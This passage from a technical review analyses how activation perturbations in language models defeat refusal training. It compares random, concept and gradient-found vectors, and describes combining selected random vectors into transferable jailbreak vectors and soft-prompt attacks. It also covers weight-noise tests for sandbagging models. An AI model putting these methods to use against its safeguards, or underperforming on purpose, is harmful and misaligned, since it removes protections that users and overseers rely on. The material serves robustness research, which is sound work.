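The exponent p determines how much longer a mixture of two directions must be than a pure perturbation to break the plateau. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, where length means the sideways part, sin α · ‖x‖. At p = 2 the edge of the plateau is a circle and this factor is 1, so the mixture needs no extra length. At p = 2.4 the mixture must be about 6% longer. As p goes to infinity, the edge becomes a square and the factor approaches √2, because the plateau breaks only when the component along one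 of the directions crosses that direction's threshold.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly tested directions for 33 concepts. They computed each direction as the difference between mean activations on prompts that differ in a single respect, such as gender, wealth, language or refusal. For their strictest control, they applied the same method to randomly paired activations. The resulting "random-difference" vectors share the statistics of real activations but represent no common concept. They also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, directions found by searching for the largest downstream change, and principal components. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B. The last column, calculated from the median p, gives the extra length that an even mixture of two directions needs if both are equally sensitive.

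| Directions | Mean p | Median p | Extra length for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 2.42 | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Search for largest change | 2.21 | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |
| Random-difference | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |

The result for concepts also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when the layer, threshold or measure was changed. Mean p was always between 2.24 and 2.63. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

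### Sensitivity is a separate matter

The exponent p compares pure directions with their mixtures after dividing out each pure direction's sensitivity. So p can be 2 even when the sensitivities are very unequal, and the edge is then a long, thin ellipse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one threshold for all directions, but abandoned it because sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70 when they measured the response by KL divergence. Some directions never reached the threshold, and others crossed it at very small angles.

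This factor compares responses, not the lengths needed to produce them. If the response grew with the square of the length, as KL divergence does for very small changes, a 70-fold difference in response would correspond to about an eightfold difference in length. That would still be much larger than the difference of a few percent between a pure concept direction and an even mixture.

Concept directions tend to be among the more sensitive ones. *Finding features in transformers*, an earlier post on the same method, reports that in three models, producing a strong response took much larger perturbations along random and sparse autoencoder directions than along concept directions for language, programming language and gender. The gap varies across inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that perturbations along the wealth and gender directions in Gemma produced a larger response than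 isotropic noise on most inputs at every angle, but at some angles the share of inputs was only 63%.

### Error correction and its rivals

The explanation that motivated these experiments starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. A network that computes with many such features must suppress this interference to keep it from building up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds in 2024 that the suppression must treat feature directions differently from other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

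The observed pattern would arise if later layers responded to a feature only above some threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a typical activation contains around a hundred active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random perturbation adds a little to very many features and leaves most of them below the threshold. A perturbation along a single feature crosses that feature's threshold at a much shorter length.

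An exponent of 2 would not fit this account, because the response would then be a weighted sum of squares along at most d perpendicular axes and could not make more than d features all stand out from their mixtures. In a toy network that removes noise from features in superposition, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features and between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. The values measured in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of directions with a higher exponent.

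In one version of the toy network, with 8,192 features and 1,024 neurons, perturbations along single features broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3, those along an even mixture of two features at 4.7, and those in random directions at 5.9. Random perturbations had to be only about 40% longer than single-feature ones, far less than a factor of √d. That factor applies to crossing one particular boundary, whereas any sufficiently large change in output breaks a plateau, and a random perturbation can cause such a change by disturbing many features at once.

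Several other explanations are possible:

- **Unequal variance.** Activations vary more along some directions, and the model may simply be more sensitive there. This explains much of the difference between isotropic and matched noise. It does not explain the raised exponent, because random-difference vectors have the same covariance as real activations and principal components have the highest variance of all, yet both gave a p of about 2.
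- **Normalisation.** The rescaling before each layer might absorb some perturbations. Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost identical plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without this step. That model had started out with normalisation and lost it in later training, so the step could still contribute in ordinary models.
- **Learned robustness.** A model that predicts text well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, with or without superposition. Training may produce broad flat regions for this reason alone, or may teach the layers to return stray activations to a curved surface on which real ones lie. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might have such an origin, but argue that the difference in p would still show that the model treats some directions preferentially.

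The exponent is also an imperfect test for features. A search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features. In a later note, Ferreira da Silva describes applying the test to the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns a direction to each token. In Qwen3.6-27B, these directions lacked the raised exponent that concept directions had. Because the J-lens had otherwise seemed to work well, he and Heimersheim lowered their confidence in both the J-lens and the exponent test.

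There is good evidence that plateaus exist, and the preferential treatment of concept directions has held up in six models. The link to superposition is much less certain.

### What damping leaves exposed

The measurements suggest that the plateau extends far in most directions and much less far in a few, and random tests mostly sample those directions in which it extends far. If every direction were equally sensitive and p were 2, the plateau would be a ball. Random perturbations would then measure its radius, and the worst-case distance for a given change in output would be the same as the typical one.

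The short perturbations that change a model's behavior probably lie along directions that the model uses. If a model refuses some requests and answers others, its later layers must respond when the activation moves along whatever direction separates the two cases. Damping that removed such movements would also remove the model's ability to tell the requests apart. An attacker who adds a vector along that direction exploits a sensitivity that the model needs to work. Better suppression of generic noise would make the results of random tests look more reassuring, but the attacker would not need a longer vector.

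The output language, at least, changes near the edge of the plateau. Ferreira da Silva reports that when he steered Qwen3 from English to Mandarin, the output began to change at about the perturbation size where the internal response first rose above zero. At about 20 degrees (a relative size of 0.35), about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

There is less evidence about refusal. It was one of the 33 concepts in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's study of exponents, but they measured how activations moved on ordinary web text, not whether a model answered harmful requests. The other plateau experiments also measured changes in output or internal state, usually for a single token. Such changes can be large when a model only words its refusal differently, and even a small change can switch it between refusing and answering if the two are about equally likely. Damping should be weakest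 in late layers, because little of the network remains after them, yet Korznikov and colleagues found that harmful compliance under random perturbations dropped sharply there.

In an illustrative test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two low-sensitivity regions along the refusal direction for many tokens of a reply. Activations from an answer to a harmless question lay in one, and activations from a refusal of a harmful request lay in the other. When they moved only the activation of the harmless reply's first token into the refusal region, the model refused the question, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall in that region without further intervention. They also found a shallower region on the compliance side for the harmful request, but did not test whether moving an activation there would make the model answer.

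## What random perturbations do to refusal

Korznikov and colleagues tested on a large scale whether random perturbations defeat refusal, which the plateau experiments did not test. They found that random perturbations barely affect refusal at some sizes and regularly defeat it at others, so the premise that they rarely matter holds only for some sizes.

### A thousand random vectors

Korznikov and colleagues took their 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models always picked the highest-scoring next token, so any difference between a perturbed and an unperturbed reply came from the added vector, not from random sampling.

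The first experiment used a single request, for bomb-making instructions, and 1,000 random vectors, with relative sizes from 0.25 to 2. On Llama 3.1 8B, compliance reached 18% at relative size 2, which turns the activation by about 63 degrees. For a flat boundary, compliance should keep rising towards 50% as the perturbation grows. On Falcon3-7B, it instead peaked at 3% at a relative size of 0.75, and the replies turned to nonsense at larger sizes.

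For the full set of requests, Korznikov and colleagues chose perturbation sizes that left general ability mostly intact, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy at a relative size of 0.75, while the limit was 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon. The average compliance rates of 4.6% for Llama and 3.8% for Qwen are for these sizes. A random vector can defeat refusal in a model that does about as well on MMLU as before. MMLU answers are single letters, so the exam is a weak check on long answers, but the judge had already excluded incoherent replies from the compliance rate.

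On Llama, 387 of the 1,000 vectors defeated refusal on at least five of the 100 requests, and on Qwen 313 did. Korznikov and colleagues read these counts as a sign that the weakness pervades the models' activation space, but the counts are high mainly because each vector was tested on 100 requests. If each vector defeated refusal on each request independently at Llama's average rate of 4.6%, about 490 of the 1,000 vectors would do so at least five times. At Qwen's average of 3.8%, about 330 would. Qwen's actual count is close to this estimate, while Llama's is lower than its estimate because its failures cluster somewhat more in particular vectors.

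### Why the published rates fell

The 2025 and 2026 versions of this work report different figures. According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The averages in that version were 17% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 10% for Qwen2.5 7B. The current figures are 1% to 13%, from the 2026 version, whose abstract also appears in the ICLR programme. The 13% is the rate for fraud requests on Llama, the worst category, not an average for any model.

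The drop is probably due mainly to shorter vectors. The earlier version used relative sizes between 0.75 and 2, and the current one uses 0.75 and 0.5 for its main test. Two results that remain in the current version support this explanation. At relative size 2, compliance with the bomb-making request was 18%. Korznikov and colleagues also tuned the size to maximise compliance on one request and then tested the other 99. Ordinary random vectors made Llama 3.1 70B answer about a quarter of them, which is near the top of the old range. The range of 1% to 13% therefore describes moderate perturbations that preserve general ability, and longer random vectors can produce more compliance. The 70B result is also no evidence that a larger model is safer here.

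The comparison with meaningful directions changed too. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, each associated with a concept. According to the 2025 abstract, these raised compliance by 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The current abstract describes the two kinds as comparable, and both averaged 4.6% compliance on the full set of requests. On the bomb-making request alone, compliance was still 1 to 4 points higher with the concept directions.

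The equal averages are not fully comparable, because the random vectors were added at the middle layer and the concept directions at layer 19 of 32. Random vectors have much less effect when added at later layers. If layer 19 is already less sensitive than the middle layer, concept directions could be more dangerous than random vectors at the same layer and still have the same average here.

The two kinds also differ in how unevenly they cause harm. Of the 1,000 concept directions, 817 defeated refusal on at least one request and 353 on at least five, but the most harmful one did so on 35. If failures were independent and occurred at a rate of 4.6%, the worst of 1,000 directions would defeat refusal on only about a dozen requests. The most harmful direction represented modal verbs such as "might", and a user could not have predicted the harm from its label. A direction for Portuguese made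 the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request it had refused. People who steer models for ordinary purposes therefore risk defeating refusal by accident, whatever the result implies about attackers.

### What the rates suggest about distance

If the boundary is flat, the half-space formula gives a rough estimate of its distance from the activation. A rate of 17% at relative size 2, in 4,096 dimensions, would put the boundary at about 3% of the activation's length. The revised rates are lower, but they came from much shorter vectors and would put the boundary closer, at 2.0% for Llama (from a rate of 4.6% at relative size 0.75) and 1.5% for Qwen (from 3.8% at 0.5).

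In the flat model, a boundary at 2.0% would produce 26% compliance at relative size 2, well above the 17% in the older version. Part of the gap may come from long vectors that stop the model from refusing but also make its replies incoherent. The judge counts those replies as safe, which makes the boundary look farther away than it is.

These distances are again only illustrations, because requests with very different boundaries can produce the same average rate. The average would be 4.6% if every request failed with 4.6% of vectors, but also if ten of 100 requests failed with 46% of vectors and the other ninety never failed. In the second case, the ten requests would have boundaries only about 0.1% away. The 18% rate on the bomb-making request avoids this problem because it comes from a single request, and it gives a distance of 2.9%. All of these are distances at each perturbed token, and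 Korznikov and colleagues perturbed nearly every token at once.

### Whether random vectors work through the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in 13 chat models that erasing a single direction from the activations stops a model from refusing. Korznikov and colleagues reject the explanation that random vectors defeat refusal by pushing activations along this refusal direction. They compared the 30 most harmful concept directions with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The same argument applies to random vectors, because almost none of them point near the refusal direction in 4,096 dimensions, yet hundreds of them defeated refusal on several requests.

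This argument relies on alignment with the refusal direction being all or nothing. Whether a vector crosses a boundary depends on how far it moves the activation towards that boundary, and a long random vector moves it some distance along every direction. A random vector of relative size 2 typically has a component of about 3% of the activation's length along the refusal direction, or along any other direction fixed in advance. If a 3% shift along the refusal direction alone were enough to make refusal fail, about 16% of random vectors of this size would defeat it, even though their cosine similarity with the direction would typically be only 0.016. At a relative size of 0.75, the typical component is 1.2%, and 4.6% of vectors exceed 2.0%. We should therefore expect a similarity near zero whether or not the refusal direction is responsible.

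The signs of the similarities are better evidence than their size, because a vector that defeats refusal through the refusal direction has to push activations along it toward compliance. For the seven most harmful concept directions, the similarities ranged from −0.022 to 0.024, with three negative and four positive. At least three of the seven therefore pushed activations the wrong way and still defeated refusal, so something else must have contributed.

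Korznikov and colleagues also found that a vector that overcame refusal in one category of request was often hardly more likely than average to do so in another. Vectors that worked in hard categories had only a slight tendency to work in easy ones. If the refusal boundaries for all requests faced the same way and differed only in distance, any vector that worked on the hardest request would also work on every easier one. Different requests therefore seem to have nearby boundaries that face different ways.

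*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested vectors extracted from contrasting examples of a behaviour. It found that they could raise the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%, depending on the behaviour. The paper attributes this to overlap between the vectors and the part of activation space that governs refusal. Removing the refusal component reduced the effect but did not fully restore the model's original safety, so the refusal direction explains only part of the harm from these vectors. Nobody seems to have run the same test on random vectors, though it would be simple to remove the component along the refusal direction from each one and count how many still weaken refusal.

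### Random changes that do nothing

Several studies report that random directions have no effect on refusal. Most use the random direction as a control for an extracted one, and most of the edits are very small.

Experiments in two papers removed random directions from activations instead of adding them. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), this lowered a 320-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on one set of 150 requests from 99.3% to 98.7%, while removing the refusal direction lowered it to 32%. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B.

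In 4,096 dimensions, such an edit typically removes a component 1.6% as long as the activation for one random direction, and about 5% as long for ten. These tests therefore show that random edits of a few percent do not change refusal. They do not conflict with failures at a relative size of 0.75, which is at least fifteen times as large.

Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in the second study, was an exception. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 22% to 45% as the researchers removed more random directions, up to five. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so the part removed with five random directions has about 5% of an activation's length. The model already answered about a fifth of the harmful requests before any edit, so it may have been close to answering many of those it refused.

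Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a milder kind of refusal, in which models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters decline factual questions they cannot answer. Random directions had no effect when the perturbation was shorter than the activation. Above that length, one of three random directions made refusals partly collapse. Extracted or optimised directions worked at or below the activation's length and turned most made-up answers into the opening words of a refusal.

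Three random directions are too few to estimate a rate, but the results fit the pattern in the larger study, where short vectors have little effect and the effect of long ones depends on which direction is drawn. Kazei also found that only about a third of the Qwen3 1.7B replies that opened like a refusal turned out to be refusals, which is another reason not to score replies by their opening phrases.

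### Noise in activations and in weights

Shahani and colleagues (2025) found that adding Gaussian noise to activations raised harmful output by up to 27%. This is independent evidence that undirected noise can weaken refusal at some strengths, but the 27% figure is a maximum and cannot be compared with an average such as 4.6%. Researchers who use Gaussian noise usually report its standard deviation, which can make the noise look smaller than it is. If the standard deviation is half the typical size of an activation's components, the relative size of the noise is also about 0.5, even though each component has changed only a little.

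Researchers can also add noise to a model's weights, the fixed numbers that its layers use to transform activations. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2025) uses weight noise to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. Weight noise normally makes a model perform worse, but it often raised the scores of models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. Mistral Large was underperforming without being instructed to, and noise raised its score on 30 problems from 66.6% to 100%.

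Tice and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupts whatever holds performance down while leaving much of the underlying ability in place. Korznikov and colleagues' results are similar in that refusal, which also restrains the model, failed at perturbation sizes that barely affected MMLU. Weight noise and activation noise are otherwise hard to compare, because changing a weight alters activations at every token and in all later layers by an amount that depends on the input. Weight noise therefore has no single size relative to the activations.

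Weight noise sometimes removes a trained restraint, but it often fails to. The later *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied a variant of the method to models trained to underperform and found it unreliable. Noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been told to underperform, but the gains in the trained models were much weaker. The method also could not distinguish a sandbagging model from one that only needed better prompting.

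These studies divide the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. Taking the best of several noisy runs will produce some apparent gain by luck alone, particularly on short tests. The reported gains also apply only to the most helpful noise, and typical noise may not improve scores. Tice and colleagues found that results kept improving as they chose the best of more random seeds, up to 100.

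### Picking among random draws is a search

The same caution applies to refusal, because keeping only the random vectors that work is a form of optimisation, even though it uses no gradient. In the flat-boundary model, it is a weak form. The best of n random unit vectors in d dimensions has a component along a given direction of roughly √(2 ln n)/√d, which grows very slowly with n. In 4,096 dimensions, a single draw typically has a component of 0.016, the best of 1,000 about 0.05, and the best of a million about 0.075.

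If a boundary lies at 2% of the activation's length, as the formula suggests for Llama, an attacker who knew the right direction would need a perturbation of only that size. An attacker drawing random perturbations would need a size of about 40% to have an even chance of crossing the boundary in 1,000 draws, or about 26% in a million draws. Selecting single vectors from many random draws therefore makes failures much easier to find at a given size, but it is an inefficient way to find short perturbations.

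Combining the selected vectors makes them more effective. Each vector that worked tends to have a small component towards the failure region and is otherwise random. The vectors share this component, so it survives when they are combined, while the random parts mostly cancel. Korznikov and colleagues combined vectors that had worked on one request, and the combined vector raised compliance on other requests to about four times the rate for ordinary random vectors, averaged over the models. Compliance rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and reached 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, but on Qwen2.5 32B the combined vector was less effective than random ones. The 63.4% is not a result about random perturbations, because the vectors were chosen for having worked.

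This transfer between requests complicates the earlier finding that success on one kind of request seldom carries over to another. If each request had its own unrelated boundary, a vector built from one request would not help with the other 99. The boundaries probably share a component that is too small to notice in any single random vector but becomes clear when many are combined. It is still unclear whether that component is the refusal direction. Comparing a combined vector with the refusal direction would be more informative than comparing individual vectors with it, because the combined vector has much less randomness.

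### The sizes at which the premise holds

There is little direct evidence for perturbations between a few percent and half of the activation's length. The flat-boundary model can give provisional estimates for this range. The table covers two cases on Llama 3.1 8B: the fraud requests, with an estimated boundary at 1.3%, and the bomb-making request, with an estimated boundary at 2.9%. One rate in each column is measured, and the others are predictions for a flat boundary at that distance.

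| Relative size of the random vector | Fraud requests | Bomb-making request |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04% | less than 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.75 | 13% (measured) | 0.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 3.4% |
| 2 | 34% | 18% (measured) |

The second column's estimates for random vectors are consistent with the one check available. On the bomb-making request, concept directions produced 0.2% compliance at a relative size of 0.5 and 1% at 0.75, and random vectors produced somewhat less compliance than concept directions overall. At sizes of 1 and above, the estimates are probably too high for models like Falcon, whose language breaks down early.

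The premise therefore seems to hold at relative sizes up to about 0.25 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the same calculation gives a rate of about 0.02% for Qwen2.5 7B. Activation plateaus might make the true rates at these sizes even lower. Qwen3 1.7B, whose refusals were weak to begin with, is a reason not to extend the claim to every model. At 0.5, the premise is doubtful, since Qwen2.5 7B answered one harmful request in 26. At 0.75, it fails for the weaker categories on Llama, and at 2 it fails even for the bomb-making request.

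An experimenter could test thousands of random vectors with a relative size of 0.25 on the bomb-making request and probably see no failure. Yet the same estimates place the boundary at a relative size of 0.029 for that request, less than an eighth of the distance tested, and at 0.013 for the fraud requests. These estimates assume that the boundary is flat, and to confirm them someone would have to find a perturbation that small that causes a failure. Finding one requires more information than a model's replies to random vectors provide.

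## Perturbations found by gradient search

An attacker can use a gradient to move an activation towards a failure instead of relying on a random vector to reach one by chance. Computing the gradient takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the model.

### How the search works

The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that falls as the output approaches the desired one. A common choice is the negative log-probability of a reply that begins by agreeing to the request. If g is the gradient of this loss L at an activation h, then for a small perturbation δ

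L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + g·δ

Among all perturbations of length ε, the one pointing opposite to g lowers this approximation the most, by ε‖g‖. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by ε‖g‖/√d, and is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. In 4,096 dimensions, the gradient step is therefore about 64 times as effective, the same ratio as for a flat boundary.

Many attacks use only the sign of each component of the gradient g, moving every number in the activation up or down by the same amount. If the components of g are normally distributed, this step has about 80% of the effect of a step of the same length along the full gradient.

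The approximation gets worse with distance, so a thorough search takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. To test robustness at a given relative size, the researcher sets a size limit, and the program shortens the perturbation whenever it exceeds that limit. Without a limit, the search can only show whether some perturbation, however large, produces the output.

Theory suggests that the distances can be short. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that, in simple networks with random weights and layers that narrow with depth, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, almost always reverses the sign of the output. In 4,096 dimensions, ‖x‖/√d is 1.6% of the input's length, similar to the 1.3% to 2.9% that the flat-boundary model gave for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. But the theorem does not confirm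 those estimates, because trained transformers do not have random weights and the logarithmic factors could be large.

### Searching over vectors and over tokens

An attacker who can change only the text has a harder search, because each change must replace one token's fixed embedding with another's. The gradient predicts the effect of small steps well but is unreliable for changes this large. Token searches therefore use it to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one.

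Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of search with random substitution in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They used the search to replace 5% or 30% of the tokens in encyclopedia text, and put random tokens at the same positions in a control text. They measured the loss, which rises as the model predicts the text less well. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss was 3.92 on the original text. Replacing 5% of the tokens raised it to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with chosen ones. Replacing 30% raised it to 8.52 with random tokens and 11.03 with chosen ones. The chosen tokens raised the loss more in all six models tested, which had at most about 1.5 billion parameters.

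In GPT-2, the chosen tokens raised the loss only about 1.5 times as much as random ones, far below the factor of 64 for small steps in activation space. One reason is that a random token is already a large change. Another is that the search targeted general disruption, which random changes also cause, rather than a particular failure such as answering a harmful request. The experiment did not measure refusal.

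Most of the search's advantage also seems to come from testing the candidates. When Chan and colleagues cut the shortlist to the one candidate ranked highest by the gradient, the loss at 30% was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With 100 candidates, it was 11.65.

An attack can succeed even if the optimisation did not help. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tracked several token attacks as they ran. On all but one of the models, optimisation barely changed the outcome of an attack that starts from handwritten prompts, so its success there came mostly from those prompts.

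*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) optimised 80 input vectors against one language model and then tried them on others with activations of the same dimension. The vectors did not work on the other models, whereas adversarial text often transfers. An attacker who searches over vectors therefore needs the target model's own gradients.

### How much text one activation can control

In 2023, Fort used gradient search to measure how much output an attacker can dictate through activations. He took random tokens as the input and another random sequence as the target, then searched for a perturbation just after the embedding layer that made the model produce the target exactly. The longest target that succeeded half the time, t_max, followed

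t_max = κfa/n

Here a is the number of tokens whose activations the attacker perturbs, f is the fraction of dimensions perturbed in each activation, and n is the number of input-target pairs for which the same perturbation must work. The constant κ, which depends on the model, is the number of output tokens that one fully perturbed activation can control.

Fort explains κ by counting bits. An activation has d numbers stored with p bits each, so the attacker sets dp bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. If the attacker must control χ input bits for every output bit, then

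κ = dp/(χ log₂V)

With d = 512, p = 16, V = 50,000 and χ = 20, the attacker sets 8,192 bits and needs 20 × 15.6 = 312 of them per output token, which gives a κ of about 26. The Pythia model with 512 dimensions had a measured κ of 24.2. The table lists the results for all eight models, which range from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

| Model | Dimension d | Output tokens per perturbed activation (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
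|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

The abstract's range of 16 to 25 input bits per output bit fits the Pythia family but not the other three models. Control also grows only roughly in proportion to dimension, since the largest Pythia model allowed less control than the second largest.

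Fort made the same calculation for token substitution in the smallest Pythia model. Substituting tokens took about 8 input bits per output bit, compared with about 22 for changing activations. It was therefore more efficient per bit, even though it gives an attacker much less control overall.

Later work on text compression extended the measurement to larger models. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised one input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from a book or 792 tokens of random words from one vector. Pythia 1.4B could reproduce 139 tokens of random words, close to Fort's 128 random tokens.

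Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of information about the text the vector supplied. Counting each dimension as 16 bits, their results for random words imply about 14.5 input bits per output bit in Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters, and between 25 and 30 in three Pythia models. Within the Llama family, the information supplied is therefore almost exactly proportional to the vector's dimension, but the ratio differs between families.

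Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov et al., 2026) found that the remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens and made the rest of the text go wrong when the model had to continue from its own output. Tarasov and colleagues therefore required every token to be correct, and one vector could still make Llama 3.1 8B produce 1,438 tokens on average. Many different vectors work for the same text. When they repeated the search from the same starting point with different step sizes, they found equally good vectors that were far apart and nearly perpendicular.

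The number of dimensions an attacker can set therefore limits how much text the attacker can dictate. Defeating refusal requires much less control, because choosing between refusing and answering takes about one bit. With χ at 20, one or two dimensions would be enough if the attacker could move them any distance.

A robustness test has to limit how far the perturbation moves the activations, because an attack that succeeds without a limit may still need a large perturbation, even in the worst-case direction. Fort left size-limited perturbations to future work.

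### Attacks on aligned and unlearned models

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used gradient search to get past a model's refusals. They added one to 20 vectors after the embeddings of a harmful request and optimised them until the model began its reply by agreeing. This took nine steps on average and was about four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

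Schwinn and colleagues tested four models this way, of which the chat version of Llama 2 7B is the most relevant to refusal. Mistral 7B was a base model without refusal training, LlamaGuard is a safety classifier, and earlier token attacks succeeded far more often on Vicuna than on Llama 2. On Llama 2, attacks with 20 vectors succeeded on 68.5% of requests when the researchers counted only the first reply that opened as intended, and on 100% when they counted a success at any checkpoint during the search. With a single vector, the rates were 53.8% and 89.4%.

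Schwinn and colleagues also optimised one vector on a quarter of the requests and tested it on the rest. The final vector succeeded on 89.7% of them, so a single perturbation can defeat refusal across many requests.

The success rates come from searching replies for refusal phrases, so gibberish counted as success. The scored text also continued from the agreeing opening, which may itself have encouraged the model to comply. Two other measurements suggest the attack did more than break the model's language. Attacked replies had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, meaning their text was more predictable, and on Llama 2 a separate classifier rated them as significantly more toxic.

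The other target was unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. It correctly answered 3.6% of 55 questions about the books, while the original model answered 34.5%. The best attack raised the score to 30.9%. A question counted as answered if a correct answer appeared at any of 100 steps of the search, including in text read out from intermediate layers. On a benchmark about invented authors, the attacks raised a score for overlap with the correct answers from about 0.28 to at least 0.49.

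Random sampling did almost as well as the attack on the Harry Potter questions. When Schwinn and colleagues drew 100 replies to each question at a high level of randomness, without perturbation, at least one was correct for 27.8% of the questions. Much of the attack's success may therefore come from the number of tries. The gradient helped more on a single try. When the attack triggered its intended opening, a reply was correct 9.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a sampled reply.

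Later work questions whether such attacks reveal retained knowledge. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about three optimised vectors were enough to extract the invented authors' details, both from unlearned models and from models that had never seen those details. A single vector could also make a model output a string of 150 random characters, which no model could have memorised.

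This objection applies fully when the attacker optimises for the answer itself, as Chen and colleagues did, because the vector can then carry the answer. Schwinn and colleagues optimised only for an agreeing opening that did not contain the answer, so the model had to supply it. The same distinction matters for refusal, since a perturbation that forces a harmful text word for word shows that the attacker can control the output, while one that only triggers agreement shows that the model will produce the harmful content itself.

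Schwinn and colleagues did not change the embeddings of the request itself because they expected this to reduce the quality of the text. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) later optimised those embeddings and found that the request could keep its meaning. This method is closer to a robustness test because the search starts from a real input and changes it. Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on perturbation length and did not study how the length needed relates to a model's robustness.

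### Random and gradient directions at the same length

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, compared random and gradient directions directly. They used 100 harmful requests and perturbed each layer in turn. For the random version, they drew a vector from a normal distribution, then shifted and rescaled its components to match the activation's mean and standard deviation. A vector's squared length is d times the sum of its squared mean and its variance, so the perturbation was exactly as long as the activation, a relative size of 1.

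The gradient version uses the loss on a short reply that agrees to the request. It keeps only the signs of that loss's gradient at the chosen layer and rescales the result in the same way, so the two versions differ in direction but not in length. The search took a single step.

The table gives the share of requests that the judge counted as answered. "Best layer" is the highest rate at any single layer. "Any layer" counts a request if the perturbation worked at one or more layers. The unperturbed rates come from a separate run.

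| Model | Unperturbed | Random, best layer | Gradient, best layer | Random, any layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18% | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 11% | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 49% | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 26% | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |

At the best layer, the gradient direction doubled the success rate on the Llama chat model and raised it by 29 points on the Qwen chat model. The Llama base model had no refusal training and already answered about half the requests, so it had little refusal behavior to overcome.

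The random rates depend heavily on the seed. With three seeds, the best-layer rate for the Llama chat model was 42%, 56% and 65%. The 82% from gradient search is 17 to 40 points higher. For the base model, the three rates were between 55% and 66%, so the 5-point drop in the table is probably due to chance. If every request had received its own random vector, the rate over 100 requests should have varied by only about 5 points between seeds. The wider spread suggests that requests shared random directions, some of which were much more harmful than others.

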